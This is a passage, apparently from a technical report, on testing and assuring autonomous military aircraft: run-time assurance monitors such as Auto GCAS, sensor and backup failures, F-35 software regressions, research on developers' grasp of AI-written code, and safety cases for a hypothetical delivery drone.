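On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* explains. A week later, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, about the risks of a rapid revision, including shortened testing. His office said he asked how the new version would prevent autonomous systems from attacking US troops by mistake. Anyone working on a current programme needs to check which version applies.

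The directive doesn't explain how to run the tests. The Pentagon's digital and AI office divides them into tests of the AI model alone, the system around it, the people using it, and the whole in realistic operations. In December 2024 the operational test office added a manual for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems. In its annual report of March 2026, that office promised to overhaul the Pentagon's test policy, guidance and manuals, so this advice may soon change too.

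### What audits have found

In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies studied how the Air Force tests AI-enabled systems. The committee found no standard, repeatable process for doing so, and recommended that the Air Force put a senior officer or official in charge of developing one.

Later requests from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) suggest that much of the equipment is still missing. *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of the office's latest annual report, calls for investment in credible simulated ranges for autonomous systems and in test sites where several unmanned systems can operate safely together. It also calls for staff with the software and data skills to measure the risks of AI-enabled systems. The office plans to study what expertise the Pentagon lost in recent cuts to its testing workforce.

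GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that 18 of 40 programmes had entered a fast-track acquisition route with immature technologies, and that few programmes were testing a complete digital prototype in a simulated operational environment. Most of the weapons it reviewed are not autonomous, so these findings show a general weakness in preparation and don't measure how well any particular autonomous system works.

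The Pentagon nevertheless wants to move quickly. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a new command for unmanned forces is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027. That leaves less than ten months to build simulators, check them against real flights and hire people who can interpret the results.

### Mechanism or performance?

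Engineers disagree about whether an assessor must understand how a learned component works or only needs to measure how well it performs. Those who favour measurement can point out that nobody understands how a pilot's brain works, yet aviation authorities license pilots after tests and supervised flying. But an examiner who sees a pilot avoid a standing man can safely assume that the pilot would also avoid a crouching one, whereas someone has to test whether the landing detector can detect a crouching man.

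Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues against autonomous weapons in ground combat because AI matches statistical patterns and can't judge intent. Ramos led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009 and authorised an attack after radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm the enemy's position. The position was wrong, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks AI might have helped by pointing out contradictions, but would not let it make the decision. Ramos allows that it may be suitable for uncluttered places such as the open ocean or structured airspace.

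The distinction between places is sensible, but there is little evidence for the rest of the argument. In Ramos's own example, a person with good information made the mistake. The Patriot shot down friendly aircraft, even though the argument implies there should be fewer errors in the sky. Showing that people make better decisions in ground combat would require comparing their error rates with a machine's in the same situations.

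The Tempe crash supports the case for studying the mechanism, because an assessor could have read the rule that 50,000 trips had not exposed. The Patriot is harder to reconcile with that argument, because its classification criteria were written down and tests had shown that it made mistakes, yet the Army sent it to war without fully fixing the mistakes or training crews to expect them.

Measured performance seems sufficient when the operating conditions are narrow, the tests sample them properly and somebody will notice if the conditions change. A sorting machine that handles the same parts in the same factory every day may qualify. The invented aircraft does not, because it will keep flying in new places and its failure limit is too strict to test directly. Knowing that its detector relies on contrast would give the testers a reason to try dust, snow and dusk, though it wouldn't prove the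 aircraft safe.

Researchers could measure how much this kind of knowledge helps. They could give two teams the same detector and test results, let only one team study the network's internals, and see which team better predicts the detector's failures in weather that neither has tested.

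## Limiting a system that is not fully understood

The service might be able to fly the invented aircraft safely with a landing-site detector that nobody fully understands, if much simpler software can take over before a mistake does harm. Aviation engineers call this run-time assurance. They set limits on what the aircraft may do and enforce them during flight, rather than trying to predict everything the complex software will do.

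### A complex controller with a simple backup

The classic design is Simplex, which was about 20 years old when *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) described it. A complex controller normally flies the aircraft. A backup controller can do much less, perhaps only brake and hover, but engineers can analyse it thoroughly. A run-time monitor checks the aircraft's position and speed, and a switch determines which controller's commands reach the motors. In one version, the software repeats these steps many times a second:

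1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor calculates where that command would take the aircraft in the next moment.
3. The monitor simulates the backup taking over from there, and checks whether the aircraft would stay within its limits and end up somewhere safe.
4. If so, the switch passes the command on. If not, the backup takes over.

The third step is necessary because an aircraft can still be within its limits when it is too late to keep it there. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which hasn't crashed yet but which no brakes could stop in time.

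None of this depends on how the complex controller works, so the controller can be a neural network, old code without documentation or a human pilot. Making the controller more complicated doesn't make the limits harder to verify, and engineers can try to prove the monitor correct even when they can't prove anything useful about the controller.

An assessor can then concentrate on understanding the small parts and whatever they depend on. Suppose the monitor, switch and backup take up 5,000 of the invented aircraft's 800,000 lines of code. The assessor has to understand those lines, the sensors that supply their data, and how well the aircraft brakes with a full load and a tailwind. The assessor also has to confirm that the other 795,000 lines can't overwrite the monitor's memory or use up its processor time.

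### When the monitor has to act

Suppose the aircraft is flying at 20 metres per second towards a wall, and the backup can slow it by 4 metres per second every second. Braking starts 0.5 seconds after the aircraft reaches the switching point, because the sensor, the monitor, the switch and the motors all take time. During the delay the aircraft covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 metres. It then needs 20/4 = 5 seconds to stop, at an average speed of 10 metres per second, which takes another 50 metres. For speed *v*, total delay *t* and deceleration *a*, the distance is

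*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) = 10 + 50 = 60 metres

The monitor therefore has to act at least 60 metres from the wall. At twice the speed, it would have to act 220 metres away, because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

The next table shows what happens if engineers set the monitor to act at 60 metres and one of their assumptions is wrong.

| What is wrong | Distance left for braking (metres) | Speed at the wall (metres per second) |
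|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 0 |
| The sensor reports 10 metres more than the true distance | 40 | 8.9 |
| The delay is 1 second | 40 | 8.9 |
| The aircraft slows by only 3 metres per second every second | 50 | 10 |
| Dust hides the wall from the sensor until it is 40 metres away | 30 | 12.6 |

The monitor's code could be flawless in every row, with a correct proof that it acts at 60 metres, and the aircraft would still hit the wall.

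Engineers can add a margin to the switching distance. Allowing for a range error of 5 metres, a delay of 0.7 seconds and a deceleration of only 3.5 metres per second squared raises it to about 76 metres. The margin doesn't help in dust, because the monitor can't act on a wall that the sensor hasn't detected. With a sensor range of 40 metres, the original delay and braking figures allow a top speed of 16 metres per second. The calculation also assumes the obstacle stays still. A child running towards the aircraft at 5 metres per second would cover 27.5 metres in the 5.5 seconds the aircraft takes to stop, so the monitor would have to act 87.5 metres away.

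### Ground-collision avoidance on US fighters

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the student's instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

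In Auto GCAS, the pilot is the complex controller. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology* explains that Auto GCAS relies on GPS and a digital terrain map. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began a recovery immediately. If that path, plus a safety buffer, would reach the ground, the system takes control and returns it once the aircraft is clear. The F-16 version has only one manoeuvre, a roll to wings level and a pull-up at five times the force of gravity. According to Hobbs and colleagues, pilots' familiarity with this manoeuvre helped them accept the system.

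Flying a controllable aircraft into the ground accounts for 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits this system, Auto GCAS, with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch put the count at 12 F-16s and at least 13 pilots, and announced that Israel's F-16s would get the system, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2 December 2026). The F-35 has had it since 2019, and the US Navy will begin installing it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*.

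This is the best service record that run-time assurance has. The laboratory also says that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of these F-16 deaths, but confirming that figure requires counting the crashes the system failed to prevent as well as the rescues. The ground is also an unusually easy hazard to guard against, because it doesn't move, maps already show it, and climbing is nearly always the right response. People who might run under the invented aircraft are harder to protect, because they move and no map shows where they are.

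### Flight tests with learned controllers

Much of the US work on AI pilots uses the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. In 2020 an AI agent beat an expert human pilot in the final of DARPA's simulated dogfighting contest. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) reports that developers later loaded an agent onto the X-62, which it flew several times against simulated opponents. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a team that trained another kind of network for live autonomous flight within six months, whereas DARPA's programme could take years. If developers can replace a controller that quickly, assessors may not finish analysing one version before the next arrives, which is a reason to put fixed limits around the controller.

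The most thorough flight test of such limits on the X-62 had a human at the controls. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes software that gradually blended the pilot's commands with a backup controller's as the aircraft neared a limit. Over several flights in September 2024, the software passed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot tried to break the limits. If these had been random samples, the results would show with 95 percent confidence only that the chance of failure was below about 19 percent. Deliberate attempts to break the limits are harder tests than random samples, so the evidence is somewhat stronger. But a neural network might make mistakes that a pilot wouldn't think to test.

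Researchers have tested such limits on neural networks mainly in simulation and on a small scale. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a simulated X-62 flown by a neural network, with limits that kept it away from other aircraft and inside a permitted area. A network trained to inspect spacecraft has flown small drones, with limits on their position and speed. Cofer reports in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* that, in a Collins Aerospace demonstration, a taxiing aircraft steered by a network stayed safe despite defects in the network. Ancel (2024) describes NASA tests of drones whose safety software runs independently of an autopilot that has not been assured.

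*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes a planned test in which a neural network would fly an aircraft in formation with another. A human safety pilot would be ready to take control at any time. The engineers would plan every scenario and simulate it before the flight, and they would leave enough space for the safety pilot to recover. These precautions are sensible for an experiment, but the invented aircraft will have nobody aboard and sometimes no operator in contact.

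### The current standard and the regulators

The main standard for this approach is ASTM F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), which ASTM still lists as active. It is written for drones and allows the complex part to be a commercial product whose source code is unavailable. The monitor, the switch, the backup and an extra component that checks incoming data must all meet the level of assurance required for the hazard. Designers must also measure every delay from the sensor's input to the end of the recovery.

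The standard limits protection to conditions in which the monitor can detect the problem and a backup can fix it. If the invented aircraft's monitor works in winds up to 15 metres per second but its backup can hover only in winds up to 10, the aircraft has to stay on the ground when the wind is above 10. ASTM also tells designers not to use run-time assurance to make up for a badly designed controller.

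Following the standard doesn't guarantee approval. ASTM noted in its 2021 text that no accepted formal guidance existed for certifying commercial drones with such components. EASA, Europe's aviation regulator, published its first proposal for AI rules on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The proposal covers AI that assists people or works with them. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation.

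EASA said it would initially limit how critical an AI system's task could be and would not allow safety-related systems to keep learning in service, according to a statement quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. These limits would probably rule out an aircraft that chooses its own landing site with no operator in contact.

US military aircraft have their own airworthiness criteria. *Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) says these criteria make neural-network controllers difficult or impossible to certify, and examines run-time assurance as a way around the problem.

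### Faulty sensors and unsafe backups

A monitor adds little protection against a fault that causes both the monitor and the controller to fail. Suppose the invented aircraft's controller steers towards an obstacle once in 10,000 flight hours, and the monitor fails to stop one in 1,000 of these approaches. If the failures are independent, the aircraft has one collision in 10 million hours, which just meets its limit. But if both use the same range sensor, and a fault in that sensor causes a collision once in 100,000 hours, the collision rate will be at least a hundred times the limit.

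Checks on the data can catch some of these faults. A sensor stuck at 200 metres would pass a simple range check, because 200 metres is a believable distance. It would fail a check that the distance shrinks by 20 metres every second as the aircraft approaches the wall. But a sensor that always reads 10 metres too long would pass both checks. A second sensor of a different kind could reveal the error, though the monitor then needs a rule for what to do when the two disagree.

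Auto GCAS must not activate when a system it depends on has failed. If it activated with a faulty navigation unit, it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The rule prevents this, but it leaves the pilot without automatic protection against hitting the ground until the fault is gone.

A backup can also be unsafe in some states. Auto GCAS must not begin its pull-up when the aircraft is flying too slowly or its angle of attack is already too high. For the invented aircraft, hovering is safe only while the battery lasts, so the monitor must also intervene while there is still enough charge to reach a landing place that people have already checked. Otherwise the backup would rely on the same detector whose errors it is meant to guard against.

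An added limit can conflict with existing ones. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and also about to leave its permitted area. If separate monitors deal with the most urgent danger first, the aircraft may avoid the ground but cross the boundary. A combined system could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but such a system costs more and takes longer to build.

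Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, describe a way to use a backup that nobody has proved safe. The monitor checks each new backup plan before accepting it. If a plan fails the check, the aircraft can fall back on the last plan that passed. In their case study, neural networks sometimes gave unsafe commands to a group of F-16s, but the method provably prevented collisions. The proof depends on the monitor having an accurate model of how the aircraft moves. The checks are useful because a learned backup can fail in the situation that calls for it. Cofer (2023) reports an analysis of one collision-avoidance network that did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance.

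### Why crews switch protection off

Larger safety margins make a monitor intervene more often when nothing is wrong. Suppose the hypothetical aircraft's monitor needlessly aborts one landing in 1,000, and a real emergency occurs in one landing in 100,000. The operators would see about a hundred false alarms for every real emergency, and each false alarm would disrupt a delivery to a post waiting for supplies.

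During the development of Auto GCAS, a collision-avoidance system, one pilot said that a single false "fly-up" would probably make pilots turn the system off. Its designers put "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. This order makes sense because the system can't save a pilot who has switched it off.

To find out when an intervention would annoy pilots, researchers in 1995 had them fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that a recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment, because an alert pilot would already have acted. Pilots can choose a setting with smaller buffers for low flying, which gives less protection, or turn the system off. Hobbs and colleagues report that the off switch increased pilots' trust.

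Repeated switching between the controllers is another nuisance. If the backup takes over 60 metres from the wall and returns control at 61, the complex controller may immediately steer the aircraft toward the wall again. Engineers can prevent this by making the backup keep control until the aircraft is, say, 80 metres away, or until an operator has investigated the problem.

### Harms that no sensor measures

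A monitor can enforce a limit only if it can measure how close the aircraft is to breaking it. It can do this for limits on height, speed and distance from a wall. It could not enforce "do not land on a person" without its own way of recognising people, which is the task that made the learned detector necessary. A second network could act as the monitor, but if it were trained on similar photographs, it would probably miss many of the same people.

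Engineers can sometimes have a monitor check a measurable substitute for something it cannot detect directly. To keep an aircraft from landing near people, for example, a monitor with a heat sensor could block landings near anything at body temperature. This would work well on a cold night, but at noon in a desert the ground can be as warm as a person, and the monitor would either miss people or block every landing.

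A monitor could enforce the Pentagon's rule that an autonomous weapon must stay within the time and area its commander intended, because a clock and a position sensor can measure both. That monitor could not have stopped a Patriot from shooting down a Tornado in 2003, because the mistake was in identifying the aircraft. A rule against firing at anything that answers the electronic query for friendly aircraft would also have failed, because the Tornado didn't answer.

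The service could instead allow the invented aircraft to land only on surveyed, fenced pads. The monitor can detect whether the aircraft is over a pad, and the fence would keep most people out of danger. But somebody would have to build and guard a pad at every remote post, and the aircraft would no longer need to choose its own landing sites.

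## Keeping understanding current when software changes or AI writes it

A run-time monitor can keep an aircraft within its limits when developers replace the complex software it monitors, but only if the monitor and everything it depends on still work as they did when the assessor studied them. An update elsewhere in the system can change how they work without changing the monitor's code.

Suppose the invented aircraft's camera software stored a count of 99 people whenever the camera failed, so the landing software treated the site as crowded and refused to land. The supplier released an update that stores −1 instead, to match its other products. Nobody altered the landing software, so every review, test and proof of that program is still correct, but the aircraft now treats a broken camera as an empty site.

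An assessor can't assume that evidence about one version holds for the next, however small the change. Evidence can also go out of date when the software stays the same but its surroundings change, as happened when Ariane 5 reused code from Ariane 4.

### Checking each change

Change-impact analysis starts from the changed lines and looks for everything that could behave differently. For the camera update, a tool can list every instruction that reads the stored count, including the landing software's comparison with zero. The engineer still has to notice that −1 passes that comparison. The tool follows calls and data, so it can miss effects that spread in other ways. If the new camera code takes 30 milliseconds longer per picture, another task on the same processor may miss a deadline even though it doesn't read the camera's data. An analysis can also stop too early, as Boeing's review of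 the 737 MAX did when it followed what MCAS affected but left out the angle sensors that MCAS relied on.

Regression testing means running the old tests again on the new version. After the camera update, the old tests would all pass unless one of them disconnected the camera. Large sets of tests can take days to run, so teams often choose a subset based on the impact analysis, and anything the analysis missed may go untested. Measuring reliability again is even harder. A team that changed the emergency parachute's software every month and repeated the 2,995 faultless trials each time would need nearly 36,000 trials a year.

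Configuration records show which version of each component every aircraft carries, and so which aircraft the evidence applies to. If ten components each have two versions in service, up to 1,024 combinations could be flying, and testers have probably tried only a few. These records fail when they are incomplete or scattered. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) describes how Lockheed Martin, which builds the F-35, asks permission to deliver aircraft that don't fully meet the contract. In March 2025, 475 of 830 such deviations were still open, some after 15 years, and the programme had no comprehensive way to track them. GAO's examples are mostly worn or cracked parts, but an assessor needs complete records for software too.

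Finally, somebody has to decide whether a change is large enough to need renewed approval. The camera's supplier would probably have called its update minor. New releases can also arrive faster than assessors can evaluate them. DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, which covers fiscal 2024, warned that the pace of new F-35 software was straining the teams that test it against cyberattack, and that the military would field functions those teams had not fully tested. The next year, testers completed only three of nine planned cyber tests, mainly because the team had lost staff.

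### Why software gets harder to change

The computer scientist Meir Lehman studied the growth of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1970s. He observed that software in use must keep changing to stay useful, and that it grows more complex as it changes unless people work to prevent this. He called these observations laws, though they are unproven generalisations from experience.

Part of the reason is that a programmer in a hurry adds a special case instead of reorganising the code. The number of possible interactions also grows faster than the number of parts. A program with 20 parts has 190 pairs that might affect each other, and one with 30 parts has 435. Most pairs don't interact, but somebody has to know which ones do.

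Developers can slow the growth by deleting unused code, merging duplicates and separating parts that don't need to communicate. But each clean-up is a change that needs analysis, tests and perhaps approval. When approval is slow and expensive, programme managers have a good reason to leave old code alone, even though this makes later changes riskier.

### The F-35's two lines of software

The F-35 fighter has two generations of computer hardware in service, each with its own line of software. Nearly the whole fleet uses Technology Refresh 2 (TR-2), whose software version numbers begin with 30. Newer aircraft have TR-3, which adds a new processor, more memory and new cockpit displays, and its software version numbers begin with 40. Engineers planned for the first TR-3 version to do only what version 30R07 already did on TR-2.

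DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, part of its March 2026 annual report, covers the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. Neither line was in good condition, but they had different problems.

| | TR-2 hardware | TR-3 hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Latest software | 30R08 | 40R02 |
| Condition in fiscal 2025 | "Predominantly unusable" for further test events through most of the year | Unsuitable for dedicated operational testing |
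| Dedicated operational testing | Began in September 2025 | Expected to begin with the next version, 40R03 |

Dedicated operational tests are full missions, generally flown with the final version of the software.

The developers had planned three iterations of 30R08 and needed at least 13. The software first flew in December 2021 and was due in the field in March 2023, but it had not arrived by the end of September 2025. In February 2024 the operational testers stopped testing it because of critical deficiencies and poor stability, and resumed only limited testing that October. During fiscal 2025 they wrote 17 deficiency reports, six of them in the most severe category. Many of the 17 concerned functions that had worked in earlier versions, which DOT&E took as a sign of "inadequate integration and regression testing". DOT&E had reported the same pattern a year earlier.

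The F-35's software worked so badly on the new TR-3 hardware that the US services refused new aircraft from July 2023 to July 2024. To stabilise the software, the developers disabled some combat functions that TR-2 aircraft already had. The services then began accepting the aircraft for training. Lockheed Martin had delivered 158 F-35s with TR-3 hardware by the end of September 2025, and none of those in US service was ready for combat.

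When a working function breaks after a change, the developers either didn't foresee the effect or didn't check for it in time. The 17 reports are therefore fairly direct evidence that the programme couldn't keep its knowledge of 30R08 up to date. The delays are weaker evidence because they had other causes. GAO found that TR-3 also had an immature processor design, a late sensor system and parts shortages. Test pilots found that TR-3 sometimes failed to start because of a combination of software and hardware flaws.

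The programme was also short of test aircraft. It had moved most of its development test aircraft to TR-3, and funding and contracting delays left the operational testers without enough properly equipped ones. The Aviationist (2026), a military aviation news site, emphasises this shortage most, and notes that the public report omits classified details. The shortage can explain why testers found faults late, but not why functions that used to work broke.

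Simulators need updating as well. The Pentagon's main F-35 simulator needs a new aircraft model to match the 30R08 software. The programme planned to finish accrediting that model for operational tests in early fiscal 2027, about five years after the software first flew. Until the model is accredited, testers can't use the simulator to judge how 30R08 would perform in large battles.

The fleet's records leave out some failures too. When the F-35's mission systems become unstable, a pilot may have to reset them in flight, which could be disastrous in combat. The maintenance system doesn't record these resets automatically, and pilots often don't report them. DOT&E therefore warns that the official reliability figures don't accurately reflect the instability. Without complete records, the programme can't easily tell whether a new software version is better than the last.

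Readiness figures are weaker evidence about software because other problems also affect them. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) found that the share of time F-35s could perform at least one of their missions fell from 67 percent in fiscal 2021 to 44 percent in fiscal 2025. According to Marine Corps Times' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026), Air Force officials blamed part of the latest drop on software delays, but also on scarce parts and corrosion. F-35s still flew combat missions over Iran in 2026. While new software is still changing, it can be sensible to keep an older version whose faults people know.

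### Do developers understand code that AI wrote?

Change control works best when somebody understood the previous version, but a developer who asks an AI system for code may submit it without ever understanding it.

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tested this with 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each participant wrote one short Java program alone and another with an AI chatbot. The participants then looked for errors that the researchers had planted in both programs and in a third program they had never seen.

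| Code | Planted errors found | Estimated time per error found (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 32.5 |
| Written with AI | 80% | 41.6 |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 87.2 |

The participants understood the AI's code less well than their own, but much better than a stranger's. The difference in time between the first two rows is only just statistically significant. AI also cut the average programming time from about 25 minutes to 15, so the participants were still about ten minutes ahead after searching for errors, but they missed one error in five instead of about one in nine. The programs were very small and the participants had finished them shortly before, so the difference might be larger in a big system a year later.

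Coding agents, which edit a program's files directly, may have a larger effect. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a variant of tic-tac-toe. Half used an agent, and the rest used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. The agent users produced more accurate programs but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code, a difference researchers usually call large. When all the students then had to extend their programs without an agent, the agent users did little better, despite starting with better code.

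Half of those questions tested whether students remembered what was in their code, which matters little to a maintainer who can look it up. The agent's users did not do clearly worse on questions about what would happen if a piece of code changed, which come closest to change-impact analysis. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about maintenance than its headline result suggests. Still, students who approved the agent's edits file by file, and so presumably read more of them, scored below the chatbot group's average, which is worrying.

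AI can also make it harder to learn the skills that reviewers need. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes an experiment in which 52 developers were randomly assigned to learn an unfamiliar Python library with or without an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group scored 50 percent and the other group scored 67 percent, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. The AI group was not significantly faster. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports that the gap was largest on questions about finding and explaining errors. The company sells AI coding tools, so it had no obvious reason to want this result.

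How developers used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. Those who asked for explanations, or asked only about concepts, averaged 65 to 86 percent, while those who mostly left the writing or debugging to it averaged 24 to 39 percent. But the developers chose how to use it, so the more curious or capable ones may simply have asked more questions.

The best evidence on the other side comes from *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025), an experiment with 151 participants, 95 percent of them professional developers. Some added a feature to a Java web application, with or without AI. New participants, assigned at random, then extended that code without AI. They worked about as quickly and as well on code written with AI as on code written without it. The experiment took place in late 2024, before coding agents were common.

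These results are compatible because Borg's team tested whether AI-assisted code is harder for a newcomer to work with, while the other experiments tested what the code's author knows about it. An assessor is always a newcomer to the code, but can normally ask the author why a delay lasts eight seconds. If an AI system chose the delay and the developer accepted it without asking why, nobody may know the reason.

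All four experiments used models that are now well behind the best. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but this may give developers less reason to read the code they accept.

### Defects and the review load

AI-written code adds to the assessor's work whether or not it is worse than human code. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) used static analysis on about 302,600 changes labelled as AI-written in 6,299 public projects. About 9 percent of the changes introduced at least one problem, and 22.7 percent of the tracked problems were still there in the latest version. Most of the problems were matters of style and upkeep, such as unused variables, and the AI tools removed slightly more of those than they added. But they added more correctness and security problems than they fixed.

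The researchers didn't make the same measurements for human-written changes, so their figures don't show that AI is worse. The figures also transfer poorly to flight software, because more than four-fifths of the correctness problems were references to undefined names in Python, which a C compiler would normally reject.

Liu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that is more relevant to long-lived systems. In 807 projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, development sped up temporarily, but the code's complexity rose and stayed higher. Lehman's observation predicts this when people add code faster than they tidy it.

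Careful reviewers read perhaps 200 to 400 lines an hour. If AI systems produce 10,000 new lines a day, reading them all takes

10,000/400 = 25 hours to 10,000/200 = 50 hours

of reviewers' time every day. Few people can review carefully for more than about five hours a day, so the project would need five to ten full-time reviewers just to keep up. In one public project, Anthropic's AI-written C compiler, Claude added nearly 500,000 lines within a few weeks. Reading them once would take 1,250 to 2,500 hours.

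Reading every line isn't enough either. Participants in a study by Oertel and colleagues missed a third of the errors in code they had never seen, even though the programs were tiny and the participants knew there were errors to find. A tired reviewer reading the tenth large change of the day will probably miss more.

A project can keep the amount of review manageable by reviewing code more carefully the more harm it could do. The invented aircraft's monitor, switch and backup have 5,000 lines in total, which take 12.5 to 25 hours to read. People can write and review those lines carefully and let AI write the cargo video software, provided that the video software can't interfere with the rest.

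### What the standards allow

Neither of the main US standards for this kind of software forbids AI-written code. The safety tasks in MIL-STD-882E are the same whether a person or an AI wrote the code. A military customer can set stricter rules in the contract.

DO-178C, the civil aviation standard, likewise sets the same objectives for AI-written code as for any other. Developers who want to rely on a tool's output instead of doing a required check must first qualify the tool by showing that it is dependable enough for that job. A language model that can give different answers to the same request would be very difficult to qualify. In practice, then, developers may use AI to write flight software but must verify the result as if a person had written it.

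DO-178C's independent checks are weaker if a company has one copy of a model write the code and another copy check it, because both may misread a requirement in the same way. The assessor should want a person or a different method to do the independent check.

### Using AI to keep up

AI can also do much of the work that people neglect. After every change, it could trace the effects, write new tests, update the documentation and point out where two suppliers' assumptions conflict. It can also look for flaws in each new version and repair proofs that changes break. Few programmes could afford enough engineers to do all this by hand, so AI might help people understand large systems better than they do now.

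The value of AI-written tests depends on how the AI determines what the software should do. If an engineer gives it only the landing software's code, it may write a test confirming that a camera count of −1 allows a landing. That test will pass, and it will fail if someone later corrects the mistake. If the AI also has the requirement "never land without a working camera", it can write a test that exposes the mistake by failing.

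AI explanations have a similar weakness. An AI system can describe what an undocumented function does, but it can only guess why the programmer wanted it unless somebody recorded the reason. Explanations also may not help readers as much as they seem to. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), people who read code with AI help did no better on a comprehension quiz than people without it. Their reaction times to a separate signal were 11.2 percent slower, a sign of greater mental effort, but they didn't report working harder. The quiz had only four questions, so it could have missed a small benefit.

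Translating old code is perhaps the most ambitious use. DARPA's TRACTOR programme (Translating All C to Rust) aims to translate C programs automatically into Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that C allows. This could remove a whole class of security flaws from old systems that nobody has time to rewrite by hand.

Translating a program into another language changes every line at once, so engineers need to renew most of the evidence about the old program. They can run both versions on the same inputs and investigate any difference, but small differences are easy to miss. In C, a one-byte counter like the Therac-25's returns to zero after 255. In Rust, adding one to the counter at 255 stops the program in a normal test build but returns the counter to zero in a normal release build.

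The translator also has to decide what to do with the old program's mistakes. A literal translation of the camera software would still store −1. A good Rust programmer would have it return either a count or an explicit "no picture". The compiler would then reject the landing software until it handled both cases, which would alert someone to the forgotten one. But the old code lands the aircraft when there is no picture, so a person who knows what the aircraft is for has to decide what it should do instead.

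## Judging the evidence and deciding whether to field the system

Before a system enters service, someone has to judge whether the evidence, such as test records, proofs and hazard analyses, justifies using it despite any unanswered questions. An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or secure for a stated use. Engineers call it a safety case when it covers only safety. NASA recommends that its projects keep AI out of safety-critical uses unless the appropriate authority has approved a safety case and risk controls.

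The claim is a statement of what the system will do and under what conditions. The evidence is facts such as test results, and the argument is the reasoning that connects them to the claim. Assumptions are what the argument relies on without support. Specialists call a reason for doubt a defeater. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence doesn't support the claim, though the claim may still be true.

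A real air traffic control case may run to more than 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents, according to *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025). A case for one hazard of the invented aircraft fits in a few lines.

### A short case for the invented aircraft

Suppose the developer claims that the aircraft will land on a person at most once in 10 million flight hours when delivering to the service's remote posts in daylight. This allots the whole failure limit to one hazard, which is generous to the developer. The aircraft makes one landing per flight hour. It carries a heat sensor as well as the camera, and a formal proof shows that the software never lands the aircraft while either one reports a person. The developer argues that three things must therefore go wrong together for the aircraft to land on someone.

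| What must happen | Chance | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody is at the chosen site | 1 in 100 landings | A year of video from the posts |
| The camera's detector misses that person | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 trials with people or heated mannequins, no misses |
| The heat sensor misses the person too | 1 in 100 | 300 trials, no misses |

1/100 × 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1 in 10 million

The assessor starts by checking which software the developer tested. The 3,000 trials used version 4 of the detector, but the aircraft will carry version 5, which the developer has retrained on photographs of snow. Running the recorded pictures through version 5 takes little effort. If it misses people in 30 of the 3,000 trials, its miss rate is about 1 in 100, which puts the aircraft at ten times the limit. If it misses nobody, the developer can still use most of the evidence from the trials, but has to fly version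 5 as well, because it may steer the aircraft towards places that the aircraft never photographed under version 4.

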